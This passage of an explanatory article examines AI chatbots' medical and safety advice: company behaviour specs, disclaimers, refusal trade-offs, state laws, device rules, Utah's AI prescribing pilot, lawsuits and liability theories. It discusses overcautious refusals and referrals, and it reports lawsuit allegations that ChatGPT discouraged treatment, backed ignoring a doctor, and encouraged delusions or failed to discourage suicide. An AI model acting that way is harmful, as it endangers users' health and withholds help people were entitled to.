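The rules also miss most of the dangers outside medicine. Anthropic's eleven high-risk areas include law, housing and public benefits, but not tides, wild mushrooms or mountain routes. (Its separate rules on physical danger apply to machines that a model controls, such as vehicles.) OpenAI's test depends on whether advice requires a licence, and advice about when the tide will cover a causeway doesn't. Lawmakers license professions for many reasons, so a licence requirement is only a rough guide to whether a wrong answer could be fatal.

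### How the companies want their models to answer

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) calls for them to give medical information with a short disclaimer, but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. In one example, a user gets dizzy when standing up. The approved reply explains that the usual cause is a drop in blood pressure, lists some reasons for it, and describes when to see a doctor. The rejected reply is "You have orthostatic hypotension", the medical name for that drop. The approved reply is safer because it leaves room for other causes and tells the user what would make the dizziness serious.

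In another example, about a gas leak in a kitchen, OpenAI rejected a reply that sent the user to try the valve in the basement and approved one that suggested getting out and contacting the emergency services or the gas company. The approved advice is right, but its wording, "you might consider leaving the area immediately", is oddly tentative for a gas leak. A model could also break OpenAI's rules by refusing to help. When a user asked about their knife technique, OpenAI wanted the model to point out the loose grip, and marked a reply that only recommended professional guidance as a violation.

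The edition of 29 October 2026 relies more on judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address". The company organises the document around five values, including care, which involves following relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A model that followed pharmacists' norms might have found out about the warfarin.

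Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the older examples are probably still a fair guide. Under the new edition, a model should point out consequences the user has overlooked but leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. Many safety questions are difficult. In the ChatGPT Health study, for example, doctors disagreed about how urgently the asthma patient needed care.

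Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. The document mostly explains the reasons for good behaviour, but it sets a firm default for emergencies. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should refer them to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the business running the chatbot has instructed otherwise. A recipe assistant built on Claude should therefore give this help to a cook who mentions crushing chest pain. However, the default depends on Claude recognising the danger, and a question like "My mum's knees are bad too, can she have the same?" gives little sign of danger.

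### Refusals, warnings, referrals and missing summaries

A company has several ways to handle a risky question, and each can go wrong:

| What the product does | When it suits the question | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | Any answer is likely to do harm | The person asks a worse source, or acts with no information |
| Answers with a warning | The answer is useful and the reader can check it | The reader stops noticing a warning that appears everywhere |
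| Refers the person to someone else | The answer needs an examination or a patient's history | Helplines fill with trivial calls, and people with no doctor get nothing |
| Shows no AI summary | The reader should go straight to the sources | A slightly different search brings the summary back |

The last failure happened when Google removed its summaries for two searches about liver tests. The third is familiar to the French poison centres.

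Refusals are hard to judge because the person who receives one seldom reports what happened next. If a teenager has already taken too many tablets and asks how many are dangerous, a refusal that includes a poison centre's number is much better than a bare one, which wastes time the centre could use to help.

Medical disclaimers in AI answers have become rarer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested successive models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images. Those models are now old, but the drop is so large that a doubtful medical answer will probably come without a disclaimer.

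Google has promised that AI Overviews will tell people "when it’s important to seek out expert advice". Gregory reported in the *Guardian* article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the summaries carry no disclaimer when people are first shown medical advice. Google had responded to the newspaper's January investigation by saying that its summaries recommend expert advice. Both claims could be true, because a summary can tell readers to see a doctor about a lump without telling them that the summary itself may be wrong.

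Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT, who helped test people's trust in AI medical answers, told Gregory that disclaimers interrupt automatic trust. He also pointed out that users may leave out context or misread their symptoms, which is a good reason to put the warning where they will see it before they act. In experiments, warnings have lowered people's trust, but they have not been shown to improve people's decisions. Specific warnings, such as "don't take this with a blood thinner", are probably the most useful because they give the reader something to check.

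### Laws on posing as a professional

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids companies to use terms, letters or phrases in an AI product or its advertising that imply that a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice. The boards that license doctors, nurses and other professionals can enforce it. They could act against a company whose chatbot calls itself a doctor and signs its replies "MD", but the law does not prohibit a chatbot from giving a wrong dose if nothing implies that the advice comes from a licensed professional.

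Illinois and Nevada went further in 2025, but only for mental health. Illinois forbids companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the therapy, and forbids professionals to let AI make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Nevada bars companies from offering AI programmed to do the work of a mental health professional, and from claiming that their AI can do that work.

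The California law is easier to apply, because an official can read a product's name and advertising. It protects people from one false reason to trust a chatbot. The other two states' laws address the advice itself, but whether they apply depends largely on what a company says it is selling. They clearly cover a product sold as a therapist, but it is less clear whether they cover a general chatbot that someone talks to about grief every night.

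### When software becomes a medical device

Medical device law also depends on what the maker says its product is for. In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, along with some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. The second exclusion applies only if the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

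The exclusion does not cover recommendations to patients. A program that suggests a lower dose of warfarin could therefore be exempt from the device rules when a pharmacist uses it, but subject to them when its maker offers it to patients. The pharmacist can catch a mistake in the suggested dose.

The European Union's rules on medical devices, adopted in 2017, also go by the maker's stated purpose. General-purpose software doesn't count as a device, even when a hospital uses it, and neither does software for wellbeing. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is classed by the severity of the harm those decisions could cause, as in the most cautious of the car engineers' methods. It is at least class IIa, rising to IIb if a decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and to III, the strictest class, if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

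OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment warns users and also helps keep the product outside the medical device rules, although regulators can also look at how a company promotes a product. The weakness of this approach is that the legal category depends on the maker's purpose, while the danger comes from how people use the product. Someone who uses the chatbot at midnight to decide whether to go to hospital is using it for triage, even if its maker didn't intend that.

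### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has begun to move the line according to results. In a state-approved pilot that started on 5 October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), describes how oversight loosens in stages:

| Patients | Physician's role |
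|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

Nolla's AI makes the first decision to prescribe a medicine, but it can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, but somebody had already decided to prescribe those.

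The stages reflect whether a check is worth its cost. Suppose a physician's review costs $5 and catches 90% of bad prescriptions, and a bad prescription for acne does $100 of harm on average. Reviewing every prescription is worthwhile only if more than about 5.6% are bad. If the physician finds no bad ones among the first 100 patients, the true rate is probably below 3%, and checking each prescription in advance would cost more than the harm it prevents.

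The same record would not justify loosening the checks on a dangerous medicine. If a bad prescription did $20,000 of harm on average, the threshold would be about 1 in 3,600. Treating 500 patients without a mistake would only show that the rate was probably below 1 in 167, and the company would need nearly 11,000 patients without a mistake to show that it was below the threshold. Acne is a sensible place to begin because a poor choice usually causes sore skin, and the patient can stop using the cream.

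Rare errors could still get through. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 will be affected. A physician who then checks 20 prescriptions a week would come across such a mistake about once a year. Reviewers may also miss what the patient left out. For example, doctors usually advise against some acne creams in pregnancy, but a prescription for one can look fine if the record doesn't mention the pregnancy. Following up with patients would catch some problems that reviewers can't find by reading prescriptions.

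Even so, the pilot comes closer than a general chatbot to meeting the conditions for an authoritative source, because the AI answers a defined set of questions and someone with the right expertise is looking for its errors. A good result would be evidence mainly about acne creams, so the next medicine would need its own trial.

### The suits against OpenAI

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court on 22 July 2026. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, he alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms he had before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, nearly killed him. He argues that the chatbot went beyond giving information and practised medicine without a licence, and that OpenAI put engagement and profit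 ahead of public safety. OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't intended to replace medical professionals. The day after he sued, OpenAI opened its health features to all adult users in the United States.

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, gave him dosing instructions, and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He says he was in hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting it, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

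If the allegations are true, Winters's case is one of under-triage, and Rosenthal's involves advice that took the place of a doctor's. The allegations alone don't prove either man's claims. A court would need to see what each man told ChatGPT, what it replied, and whether a better reply would have changed what happened. The conversations could be unusually good evidence. By contrast, the doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning never saw what he had asked.

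Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that the complaints allege ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

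The states can support their argument about how OpenAI presented ChatGPT by comparing what the company told the public with what it knew about the product. A court could rule on that without deciding whether software can practise medicine. A mismatch may be easier to prove than the cause of one person's illness, but a win on those grounds wouldn't settle how accurate a medical answer has to be.

### Publisher, professional or product maker

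How much an injured person must prove depends on what kind of thing a court takes a chatbot to be. In outline:

| If the law treats the AI company as | The injured person must usually show | The difficulty with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher | Much more than that the information was wrong | It writes a new reply for each reader |
| A professional | That the advice fell below what a competent practitioner would give | It has no licence, and its maker denies giving professional advice |
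| A product maker | That the product was defective and the defect caused the injury | A wrong answer may count as information instead of a defect |

Publishers have the strongest protection. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to pick and eat wild ones. A US appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy. The EU's highest court reached a similar result in a 2021 case against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court decided that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product.

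These rulings protect writers and publishers from being liable to every reader for every mistake. An AI company could ask for the same protection, but its case would be weaker because a chatbot answers one person's question about a particular bottle, while a book gives every reader the same text. Section 230, a US law, protects websites from liability for what other people post, but its protection is doubtful when the company's own model generated the text.

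Treating the company as a professional would fit tailored advice better. Doctors are liable for a wrong answer only if their care fell below a reasonable standard. A court would have to choose that standard for software. It could compare ChatGPT with a competent doctor, with other chatbots, or with what OpenAI knew its model could do. Comparing it only with other chatbots would be the most lenient test, since they could all be bad in the same way.

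In a product liability case, the court looks at the product's design, its warnings, or both. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling did not decide whether the company was liable.

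The distinction is hard to apply to a wrong dose. If a model regularly tells parents how many millilitres to give without asking the strength of the liquid, that looks like a design fault. A single wrong figure looks more like the horseradish column. It might still count as a product, though, because the court in the mushroom case accepted that aeronautical charts can. The court compared a chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. A reply of "8 mL" to a parent about to give the medicine is closer to the compass.

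Under a European Union directive that applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software, including AI, is a product. An injured person doesn't have to show that the maker was careless, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one too difficult to prove. Companies can't use their terms to exclude this liability, so a disclaimer that a parent accepted wouldn't bar an injured child's claim. But the directive's preamble says that information is not a product, so a European court will have to decide whether a wrong dose from a chatbot counts as a product or as information.
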